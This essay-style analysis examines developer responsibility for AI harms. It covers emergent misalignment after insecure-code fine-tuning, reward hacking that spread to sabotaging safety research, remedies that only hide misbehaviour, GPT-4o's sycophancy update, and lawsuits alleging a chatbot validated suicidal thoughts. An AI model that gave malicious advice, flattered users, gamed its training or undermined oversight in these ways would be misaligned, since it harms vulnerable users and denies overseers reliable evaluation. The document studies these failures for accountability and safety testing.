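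After the extra training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a set of 48. The team picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, but had fixed the 48 in advance, according to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved. Without the extra training, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo misbehaved less often than the trained GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini did so only when the researchers asked for code. In newer and more capable models, the rate on the eight selected questions reached about 50%, according to the management scholar Carlos Carrasco-Farré in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026).

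The team also trained comparison models, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes again. One set of training examples paired the same requests with secure code. Another kept the insecure replies but changed the requests, so that the user openly asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests. The second comparison is more informative because the model learnt to write exactly the same insecure code, so whether misbehaviour spread to other subjects seems to have depended on the apparent reason for writing it.

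### Why the result surprised researchers

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that the familiar problem was a model that no longer refused harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused the napalm recipe, but it volunteered harmful advice to people who had not asked for any. Betley's team found that it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models they had deliberately trained not to refuse.

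The amount of training was also surprisingly small. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that the examples were many orders of magnitude fewer than the texts used to train the original model. The examples contained nothing about enslaving people or admiring Nazis, yet the model wrote about both. In another experiment, the team trained models on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and again got malicious answers.

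### Persona features and a quick reversal

In June 2025 Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and looked inside the model for the cause of the misbehaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they also trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. All the bad-advice sets caused broad misbehaviour, and the matching sets of good advice did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong advice, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss the subtle errors.

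To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and strengthened and weakened them one at a time. The most influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models.

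Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training texts, including villains. A villain would deliver flawed work without a warning, so training on such work makes villainous text more likely on every subject. This fits the comparison with the teacher's request, where an honest assistant would also have written the flawed code. Others have proposed additions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for instance, suggests that the training also blurs the differences between the characters a model can play.

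Wang and colleagues then reversed the effect by training the insecure-code model further on secure code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned (a table in the same paper gives 200 examples). Training on good health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still slightly above their original level at the end. Wang and colleagues also warn that other misbehaviour may be harder to remove.

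Wang and colleagues thus did with a real model what the developer did in the invented chatbot example: they deliberately made harmful answers rarer.

### Misbehaviour that began with cheating on tests

Betley's team chose the flawed examples. In reinforcement learning, bad examples can arise without anyone choosing them, because the model produces its own attempts and a program scores them. Developers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write working code may write code that ends the test program before it checks anything.

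Late in 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models which had learnt to cheat in this way also misbehaved elsewhere. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to sabotage safety research. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but it does not become malicious in general. The logic is the same as in the comparison with the teacher's request.

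Jose and Stastny reproduced both results in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They took 103 programming problems, altered the tests so that they were wrong, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. The models that learnt to cheat ended up doing so almost every time, and their misbehaviour scores rose as the cheating began. With the inoculating instruction, the scores stayed close to those of models that had never learnt to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the same remedy in the models they tested. OpenAI's researchers had also trained models that cheated on real programming tasks, and saw more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad malice.

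### How dependable the effect and the remedies are

Schreiber and Goldstein tested the insecure-code training on twelve open models, with two training runs for most comparisons and more than a million answers in all. They counted a model as affected only if it became significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code. Two of the twelve, each with more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard in both runs. GPT-4o was affected as before.

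Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misbehaviour appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the task. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learnt. In the other two, stopping in time kept 75% and 87%. Outsiders cannot stop OpenAI's training of GPT-4o partway, but a much lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment smaller, removed about three quarters of the misbehaviour. They conclude that proper training practice can avoid the effect. Seven runs are a small basis for that conclusion, though Schreiber and Goldstein report similar results with medical advice.

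Other training data produce the effect more easily than code does. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misbehaviour rates of 27% after training on medical examples, 35% on finance and 27% on sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate in Llama-3.3-70B from 0 to 40.7%, and adjusting the model's internal activity lowered it only to 21–24%. These studies use different questions, so the models cannot be ranked by their percentages.

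*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) makes the remedies look less secure. It describes models that seemed to recover almost at once when given good examples, but much of the recovery depended on the length of the replies in the training data. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misbehaviour and recovery.

Dubiński and colleagues found that several remedies can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o models on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the same questions were put in a format that resembled the code examples. The researchers also retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good conversations, many more than OpenAI had used. The rate fell to about 0.1% in the ordinary test but was still 0.41% in the code-like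 format. Inoculation prompting also left misbehaviour that a harmless instruction sometimes triggered if it resembled the training instruction. The remedies still reduced misbehaviour overall, so the researchers think they may be worth using.

### Foreseeing the exact answer or only its kind

Nobody could have predicted the antifreeze muffins, but, as with Tay's tweets, it is enough that the developer should have foreseen harm of that kind. It is harder to decide how broadly to describe that kind of harm. Every developer can foresee "some harmful output", so that description doesn't rule out any case. "Malicious answers to harmless questions after training on bad work" is narrower than that, but broader than a description of the muffin incident itself.

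One way to settle the matter is to ask whether the description would have shown the developer which precaution to take. The middle description does, because it implies that the developer should ask the model harmless questions after training and before release. Miller and colleagues' rule that developers should expect to be surprised does less well by this standard, because it gives them a reason to release a model slowly and watch it closely, but not to run any particular test.

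Suppose a company had fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024, perhaps to help security staff recognise it. The company should have known that fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so it should have checked whether the model still refused dangerous requests. This model would have passed at least some of those checks. Carrasco-Farré likewise writes that a model may keep refusing openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to harmless ones. The company would have been responsible for the insecure code, which it trained the model to write, but unlike Microsoft with Tay, it would have had a fair excuse for the advice about the husband.

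Buyl says the experiments confirmed a growing intuition that alignment methods are superficial, which suggests that some experts were already suspicious. An expert in Science Media Centre New Zealand's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI* says that retraining a model changes its answers in many areas, but presents this as a finding of the experiments, not as an earlier suspicion. An intuition among specialists is a reason to run a cheap test, but it is not enough to make a company that failed to run one responsible for everything the test might have revealed.

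### When a surprise becomes something every developer should know

The company's excuse became weaker during 2025. OpenAI knew of the effect by June, when its own staff published a replication. Other developers could have read about it in the original paper in February, Quanta Magazine in August or *Nature* the following January. It seems fair to expect a developer to act once other teams have confirmed a finding and a precaution exists whose burden is small compared with the harm. Publication alone is a poor standard, because researchers publish many findings about language models and some turn out to be wrong.

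The precaution here was cheap. If 6% of a model's answers are misaligned, the chance of seeing at least one in 48 answers is

1 − 0.94<sup>48</sup> ≈ 0.95.

A company could therefore ask each of the 48 original questions once and have about a 95% chance of noticing the problem. In January 2026, Josep Curto, who teaches business intelligence at the Open University of Catalonia, recommended that companies that fine-tune a model for one task test its behaviour in every area of safety. By then this was reasonable advice for any company with the staff to follow it.

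A test of 48 questions takes so little effort that even a modest risk justifies running it, including for a small company with a small model. Such a company would have some excuse for thinking its model safe, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that only two of twelve open models were consistently affected, both of them very large.

The work on hidden misbehaviour shows that the standard has to change as new findings appear. A developer that repaired a model in 2025 and then got clean results on the standard questions had good reason to think the repair had worked. Since April 2026, it should know that such results are weaker evidence than they seemed. Better tests are harder to design, because the developer has to guess which features of a question resemble the bad training data. Even if it guesses correctly and 0.41% of the model's answers are misaligned, a sample of 48 answers would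 include a misaligned one only about 18% of the time.

Developers who can look inside a model can foresee more. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. OpenAI has access to this activity in GPT-4o, but a hospital that fine-tunes the model through OpenAI's service does not, so OpenAI may have to do more in response to these findings than the hospital does. Product liability law has a separate test for how much scientific knowledge it expects of a producer.

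### Unpredictable models and ordinary design choices

Companies often describe large models as unpredictable, and there is good evidence that in one sense they are. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 Anthropic paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, describes how a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters. Developers can therefore calculate that error in advance, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a given day.

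Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the view that they are a "mirage" produced by the way people measure performance. Suppose a sum has a three-digit answer and the scorer accepts it only if all three digits are right. A model that gets each digit right 20% of the time will get 0.8% of the sums right, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will get 73%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a jump in the score. Kendiukhov also reports studies that still found jumps when they used continuous measures.

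If an ability only seems to appear suddenly, as sceptics argue, a developer could have seen it coming with a finer measure and may be at fault for not using one. If the jump is real, the developer had less warning and so may be less to blame.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reject more generally the idea that AI harms are surprising. Drawing on work by Raji and Dobbe, they attribute these harms to basic design choices about data, computing resources and how companies deliver their models, rather than to unanticipated emergent behaviour. They also cite the complaint that designers turn to mysticism when they claim not to understand networks they built and whose structure they therefore know. In their view, the usual way of talking about misaligned AI helps companies evade accountability.

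The complaint about mysticism goes too far. Someone can know every step of the training procedure and still be unable to predict what a model will write, which is why OpenAI's researchers needed a second network to find out what had changed. But the point about design choices is largely compatible with Ganguli and colleagues' argument. A company that builds a model to answer any question on any subject has chosen to build something it cannot test completely. It can expect some failures to remain undiscovered at release, even if it cannot predict which ones.

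The insecure-code experiments support arguments both for and against holding developers responsible. The misbehaviour resulted from the choice of training data, and using different data or stopping the training earlier would have avoided it. But the people who chose the data did not expect the result. Developers who cause harm through a design choice are at fault only if they had reason to choose differently.

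Training on harmless material may also produce broad misbehaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes models trained on data about aesthetic preferences, with no malicious content. Of 918 coherent answers to Betley's questions, 54 (5.9%) were classed as misaligned, about as many as after some malicious training. Another language model judged the answers, so some of the 54 may be mistakes. If the result holds, an ordinary design choice can cause harm even when a careful developer would find nothing wrong with the data, though the developer could still find the harm by testing the model afterwards.

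Some choices of data are riskier than others, however. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the web pages that most strongly activated the features behind the misbehaviour and found stories about villains and domination. Training on artificial questions and answers based on those pages reliably made models malicious, but training on the pages themselves did not. A developer therefore has an added reason for care when it converts web text into artificial conversations.

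### Traits that a developer leaves alone

A company may also decide not to shape some aspect of a model's character and let the general training determine it. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution for Claude, published in 2026 to set out how it wants the model to think and behave, that leaving a trait to general training is also a choice it is responsible for.

This is a sensible position because a model that isn't deliberately shaped still isn't neutral. Its traits depend on whichever texts and tasks happened to be in its training. The developer usually could have influenced those traits, so an omission can meet the intentional-modifiability condition as well as an action can. Unlike Peter Lee's apology for Tay, Anthropic's acknowledgement comes before any particular harm and covers a wider range of conduct. But a company can't create an independent judge of its own conduct by declaring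 itself responsible.

A developer can be responsible for leaving a trait alone without having a duty to shape it, because shaping can make matters worse. Jose and Stastny tried to prepare a model for later training by giving it about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and kept this opinion in debate, so a developer who had only asked for its opinions would have thought the preparation had worked. But after the model had learnt to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across the training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learnt to cheat without the documents.

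The word "choice" also fits some omissions better than others. A company that discusses whether its model should express political opinions, and decides to leave this to default training, has clearly made a choice. Nobody at OpenAI chose how GPT-4o would advise unhappy spouses after training on insecure code, because nobody had thought of it. In such cases the company can be responsible only for failing to check for the behaviour, and the knowledge condition determines whether it should have checked.

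An internal OpenAI model falls between the two. Wang and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o that the company used for its own evaluations and had trained to answer every request. The developers had removed the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous questions. They later discovered that it sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users who had not mentioned it. They had not intended this, but they had deliberately left out training on dangerous subjects, so they had reason to test for harmful answers to people in distress before letting anyone outside the company use such a model.

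## GPT-4o: an update withdrawn within days, and the injury suits

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people and agree with them far too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for a model that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. OpenAI had not foreseen this result, but it could reverse the release, and it withdrew the update within days. The lawsuits over GPT-4o present a harder problem because they concern people who died or became ill, which restoring an older version cannot undo.

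### How the update came to flatter people

OpenAI published two accounts in the same week. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed itself for relying too much on short-term feedback. The fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), covers the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning, using several "reward signals" that score each reply on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

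Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total, the scores are:

- frank reply: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74
- flattering reply: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

Training still favours the frank reply. If a second change moves another 20% of the weight to user feedback, the frank reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. An engineer who tests the two changes separately will find nothing wrong with either.

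OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small number of users who compared it with the old version seemed to like it. The company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers, who chat with each new model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results despite these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

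The user comparison was a poor check because it had the same bias as the new reward signal. People who enjoy flattery will say they like a flattering model.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model's behaviour was a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems of personality, reliability and deception block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

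### What OpenAI intended, could have known and could undo

In its first account, OpenAI said it wanted a personality that felt "more intuitive and effective". It did not want flattery, which its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged. But it intended to reward replies that users liked, and people often like being told they are right.

OpenAI had less excuse for its ignorance than the researchers who trained a model on insecure code. It already had a name for this kind of fault, sycophancy, and there was an obvious way to test for it, which was to describe a bad plan to the model and see whether it praised the plan. Testers often have vague reservations, and a company that stopped for all of them would release very little. But OpenAI expected this update to be "fairly subtle", so users would have lost little if it had spent another week finding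 out what was bothering the testers.

Withdrawing the update could not reverse any decisions users had already made because of it, such as resigning from a job. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and by OpenAI's own description, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. The rollback also restored the earlier GPT-4o, which several families consider dangerous in itself.

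### Users who wanted GPT-4o changed and users who wanted it back

A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* called the unearned praise manipulation and demanded to know how the model changes from day to day. Other users were fond of GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many people protested that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version that would behave more like what people had liked about 4o. He conceded that restrictions meant to protect mental health had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. That autumn, the parents of a teenager who had died complained in court that OpenAI had still not withdrawn GPT-4o. The company retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, again against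 the wishes of users who had grown attached to it.

OpenAI is responsible to all these people, and no single version of the model could have satisfied them. OpenAI responded that "a single default can't capture every preference", so it would let users choose among several personalities. This works for differences of taste, but it works badly for people whose judgement a flattering model has already impaired, since they may choose the version that harms them most.

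The demand for protection from serious injury also matters more than the demand for a preferred style of conversation. Still, withdrawing a model can hurt people who rely on it for company. A developer that encouraged that reliance should at least give them notice and help them find other support.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first important ruling on a chatbot and a death came in a case against Character Technologies, whose chatbots play invented characters, and Google. A mother named Garcia sued the two companies in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her son's suicide. She alleged a design defect, meaning that a product is unreasonably dangerous even when its maker builds it as planned. She also alleged a failure to warn, meaning that the maker did not disclose a danger it knew of or should have known of. According to *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits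 2026*, by Moody's, the defects she listed included the lack of any age check or reporting mechanism.

The defendants replied that a chatbot is a service, to which product liability law does not apply, and that the constitutional right to free speech protects its messages. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that the claims arose from the chatbot's features and not from the ideas it expressed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but that the court was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

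Lawyers disagree about how much the court decided. National Law Review writes that it found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because at this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. The judge treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its features, but the parties settled before the court examined whether those features were defective or contributed to the death.

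### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT became his closest confidant over several months, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. He died two weeks before the flattering update, so it cannot have contributed. The family blames GPT-4o in the form OpenAI had offered since May 2024.

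The alleged defect lies partly in OpenAI's written rules. Before GPT-4o, according to the lawyers, ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide. The Model Spec of May 2024 instead required it to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking care in risky situations, though the model still had to avoid encouraging self-harm. Edelson PC argues that these instructions conflict, because a model that must keep talking about suicide will sometimes reinforce the wish to die.

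OpenAI wrote these rules on purpose and could have changed them, so they meet the intentional-modifiability condition even if no single reply does.

California law has two tests for a design defect. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The family claims that GPT-4o fails both tests, and that OpenAI should have warned users about emotional dependence and about safeguards that weaken in long conversations. The design and warning claims rest on strict liability, so the family doesn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The family also claims negligence, arguing that a reasonable company would have tested the model for longer, checked users' ages and ended dangerous conversations.

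The second test involves comparing the product with safer designs. The lawyers propose automatic refusals, which OpenAI already used for copyrighted material, but a bare refusal may leave a person in distress feeling turned away. The lawyers also cite an open letter of September 2025 in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT tell such users it is not human and direct them to someone they trust or to a crisis line. This alternative seems better for the family's case because it does not simply end the exchange.

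Edelson PC also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. If this is true, OpenAI had more control than the developer in the hypothetical example of one harmful reply in 100,000 conversations, because its software flagged Adam's conversations while they were happening.

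A flag is not proof of danger, however. The lawyers put the software's accuracy at up to 99.8%. Even at that rate, one message from each of 500 million users would produce

500,000,000 × 0.002 = 1,000,000 errors.

A company should not call a user's parents because of one flagged message. Hundreds of flags on the same account are much stronger evidence, and sending the user a crisis line number does little harm if the flag is wrong.

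### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denied the allegations. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists four defences: ChatGPT did not cause the death, Adam was partly at fault, he misused the service, and federal law protects the company. OpenAI contends that the full chat history shows ChatGPT urging Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also says GPT-4o passed thorough mental-health testing before release, as 1001rss reports in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI expressed sympathy for the family but objected that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

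The misuse defence relies on the terms of use, under which minors need a parent's consent and nobody may ask about self-harm. According to PC Gamer, Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and accused the company of trying to find fault in everyone else. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's filing, which includes the phrase "unforeseeable use".

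That is the least convincing part of the defence. OpenAI had written rules for conversations about suicide and tested its models' answers on the subject, so it clearly expected such conversations. Even Ropohl, who excuses the makers of general-purpose products for misuse, wants them to guard against misuse they can foresee. Terms of use achieve little here because a teenager in distress, the kind of user the safeguards should protect, is unlikely to read them.

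Causation is a more serious issue. ChatGPT may have recommended help a hundred times and still made matters worse, so OpenAI's figure and the family's 377 flags could both be correct. The family pleads that the defects were a "substantial factor" in the death, not necessarily the only one. OpenAI refers to "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances. Selected quotations are not enough to weigh these claims fairly.

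Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act shields online services from suits over what other people post. It fits a chatbot poorly because OpenAI's own model writes the replies, and National Law Review considers the defence very unlikely to succeed. Social media companies have a better claim to it, but even they have lost in court. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content (Mondaq, *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*).

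Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot than in a social network. A social network's users write the posts and its engineers build the feed, whereas a chatbot's design produces its words. Plaintiffs can sue over a chatbot's tendency to validate whatever users say, but they will have to prove that tendency with particular replies. OpenAI also cannot argue that the model acted autonomously, because California now bars that defence.

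### The related suits

In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined Raine with eleven other suits, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and paused them all until a judge took charge of them. OpenAI supported this and the Raine family opposed it. The original request covered eight suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of these concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs in all eight allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, failed to warn users, and designed features such as persistent memory and heightened sycophancy that made people dependent.

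Joining the suits did not decide their merits. In May 2026, National Law Review still listed whether a chatbot is a product or a service as an unsettled question. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. If the courts agree, the product claims fail, but the negligence claims may survive.

One of the twelve suits comes from the estate of Suzanne Adams. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusion that she was spying on him. His estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI wanted that second suit dismissed, but Judge Richard Seeborg allowed both to continue on 13 April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as reasoning that the cause of the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as the cause of the son's.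 OpenAI may have to answer to two estates for the same conversations. Arguing that the user was himself at fault might reduce what it owes the son's estate, but it has no equivalent argument against the mother's estate because she was not the one using ChatGPT.

Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, using the same lawyers, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

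Other plaintiffs seek to hold OpenAI liable for violence by its users. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT either failed to connect the signs of danger or was never properly designed to recognise them. In November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims over that shooting (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

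A duty to warn the authorities is a forward-looking responsibility, and it would apply even if every reply had been harmless. OpenAI has a reasonable point, because a therapist is trained and knows the patient, while a company has automatic flags on strangers' messages. But the comparison with therapists fits better as the flags become more reliable.

### Two developers and one injury

Suppose two developers of equal size run the same tests on the same update, which makes their model flatter users. Both dismiss the same doubts from their testers, release the update, and withdraw it four days later. The first then learns that a user followed the model's encouragement and suffered a serious injury, while the second hears of no harm. Many people would blame the first developer more, although the two behaved identically.

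The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous as "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel pointed out that people believe nobody deserves blame for what they could not control, yet judge a careless driver who kills a child far more harshly than an equally careless driver who meets nobody on the road. The intentional-modifiability condition supports the belief but not the harsher judgment, since neither developer could choose which users would be talking to the model that weekend.

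Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander does not, which Williams called agent-regret. Other people will rightly try to console him, but they would think less of him if he accepted the consolation too easily.

One reply is that both developers deserve the same blame for the same careless decision, but only the first owes repair, because only the first has injured somebody. In terms of the responsibility relation, the two cases have the same bearer, conduct and norms, but the first has an additional addressee. The reply also partly explains the temptation to blame the first developer more, since an injury often reveals carelessness that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

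This leaves open why a developer should owe repair for something it could not control. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), the philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that people can be obliged to take responsibility for something they are not to blame for if it is closely tied to their identity or role, as when parents apologise for what their child has done. Goetze calls this moral entanglement and applies it to the people who build autonomous systems. Champagne and Tonkens propose that a volunteer accept "blank check" responsibility, but an entangled developer has no right to refuse responsibility.

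Entanglement does not show that the unlucky developer should bear the whole cost. Suppose ten developers each run a 10% risk of causing an injury that costs $10 million. On average, one person will be injured. If every developer pays $1 million into a common fund, that person receives as much as the unlucky developer would have paid alone, and ten equally careless companies bear equal costs. But a fund cannot explain what went wrong, apologize on the developer's behalf, or make the product safer. Entanglement is a better reason for the developer to do these things than for it to pay.

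The idea also needs limits, because engineers, executives and investors all have some connection with a model. The Raine family is suing unnamed employees and investors as well as Altman. Even users who clicked thumbs-up helped to train the April update. A junior engineer should not owe a grieving family what the company owes it. A person's duty should depend on how much they decided and how much they gained. This makes control relevant again, though only control over the product and not over the injury.

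Whether a very large developer harms anyone depends less on luck. Suppose a flattering model leads one user in ten million to serious harm each week. A developer with 100,000 users has about a 1% chance of harming anyone that week, while a developer with 500 million users should expect 50 injuries. The large developer can be almost certain that some users will be harmed, even though it can't know which ones. Its product also does more good, so the balance of benefit and risk for each user may be the same. But one extra test protects 5,000 times as many people, so the large developer has much less excuse for leaving it out.

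OpenAI readily took responsibility for the April update, describing its mistake in detail and calling the launch the wrong decision. In Raine, where the alleged harm is far worse, it offers sympathy but denies liability. OpenAI is entitled to dispute causation, and a frank apology could be used as evidence against it. But a duty to explain does not depend on blame, so even if OpenAI believes it did nothing wrong, it could tell the parents what its software did each time it flagged one of their son's messages.

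## False statements about people that cannot be reliably corrected

When a chatbot writes something false about people, they usually want a correction, but developers have replied that they cannot guarantee one. European data protection law, defamation law in the US state of Georgia, and German law on reputation differ on whether that reply is good enough.

### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

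In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. He had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block the date when a prompt contained his name, but only by blocking everything else about him too.

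The complaint relies on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify data that are not. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable step was available, but Article 16 does not mention reasonable steps. Article 19 requires organisations to pass corrections on to anyone who received the data, except where this is impossible. Article 16 has no such exception, which suggests that legislators did not want impossibility to excuse a refusal to correct.

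Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and adjust the model, and to fine the company. By then ChatGPT could search the web, and its answers no longer included the accusation. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. By the summer of 2025 the authority had not published a decision.

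### Why there is no entry to correct

An airline that has a passenger's birthday wrong can change one field in its records. A language model has no single field to change because it calculates a person's birthday from parameters that also contribute to many other answers. Further training on the right date may fix the answer to "When was he born?" but leave the answer to "How old is he?" wrong.

Holmen's case is even harder, because the training text may never have contained the accusation. Resnik (2024) explains in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that models can link words that seldom or never occur together. Few texts mention both *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae, but both often occur near the word "outnumbered", so a model learns that they are related. A chain of such links, from a Norwegian name and a town to news reports about crime,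 could produce an accusation that nobody wrote, which would leave OpenAI with no false document to delete.

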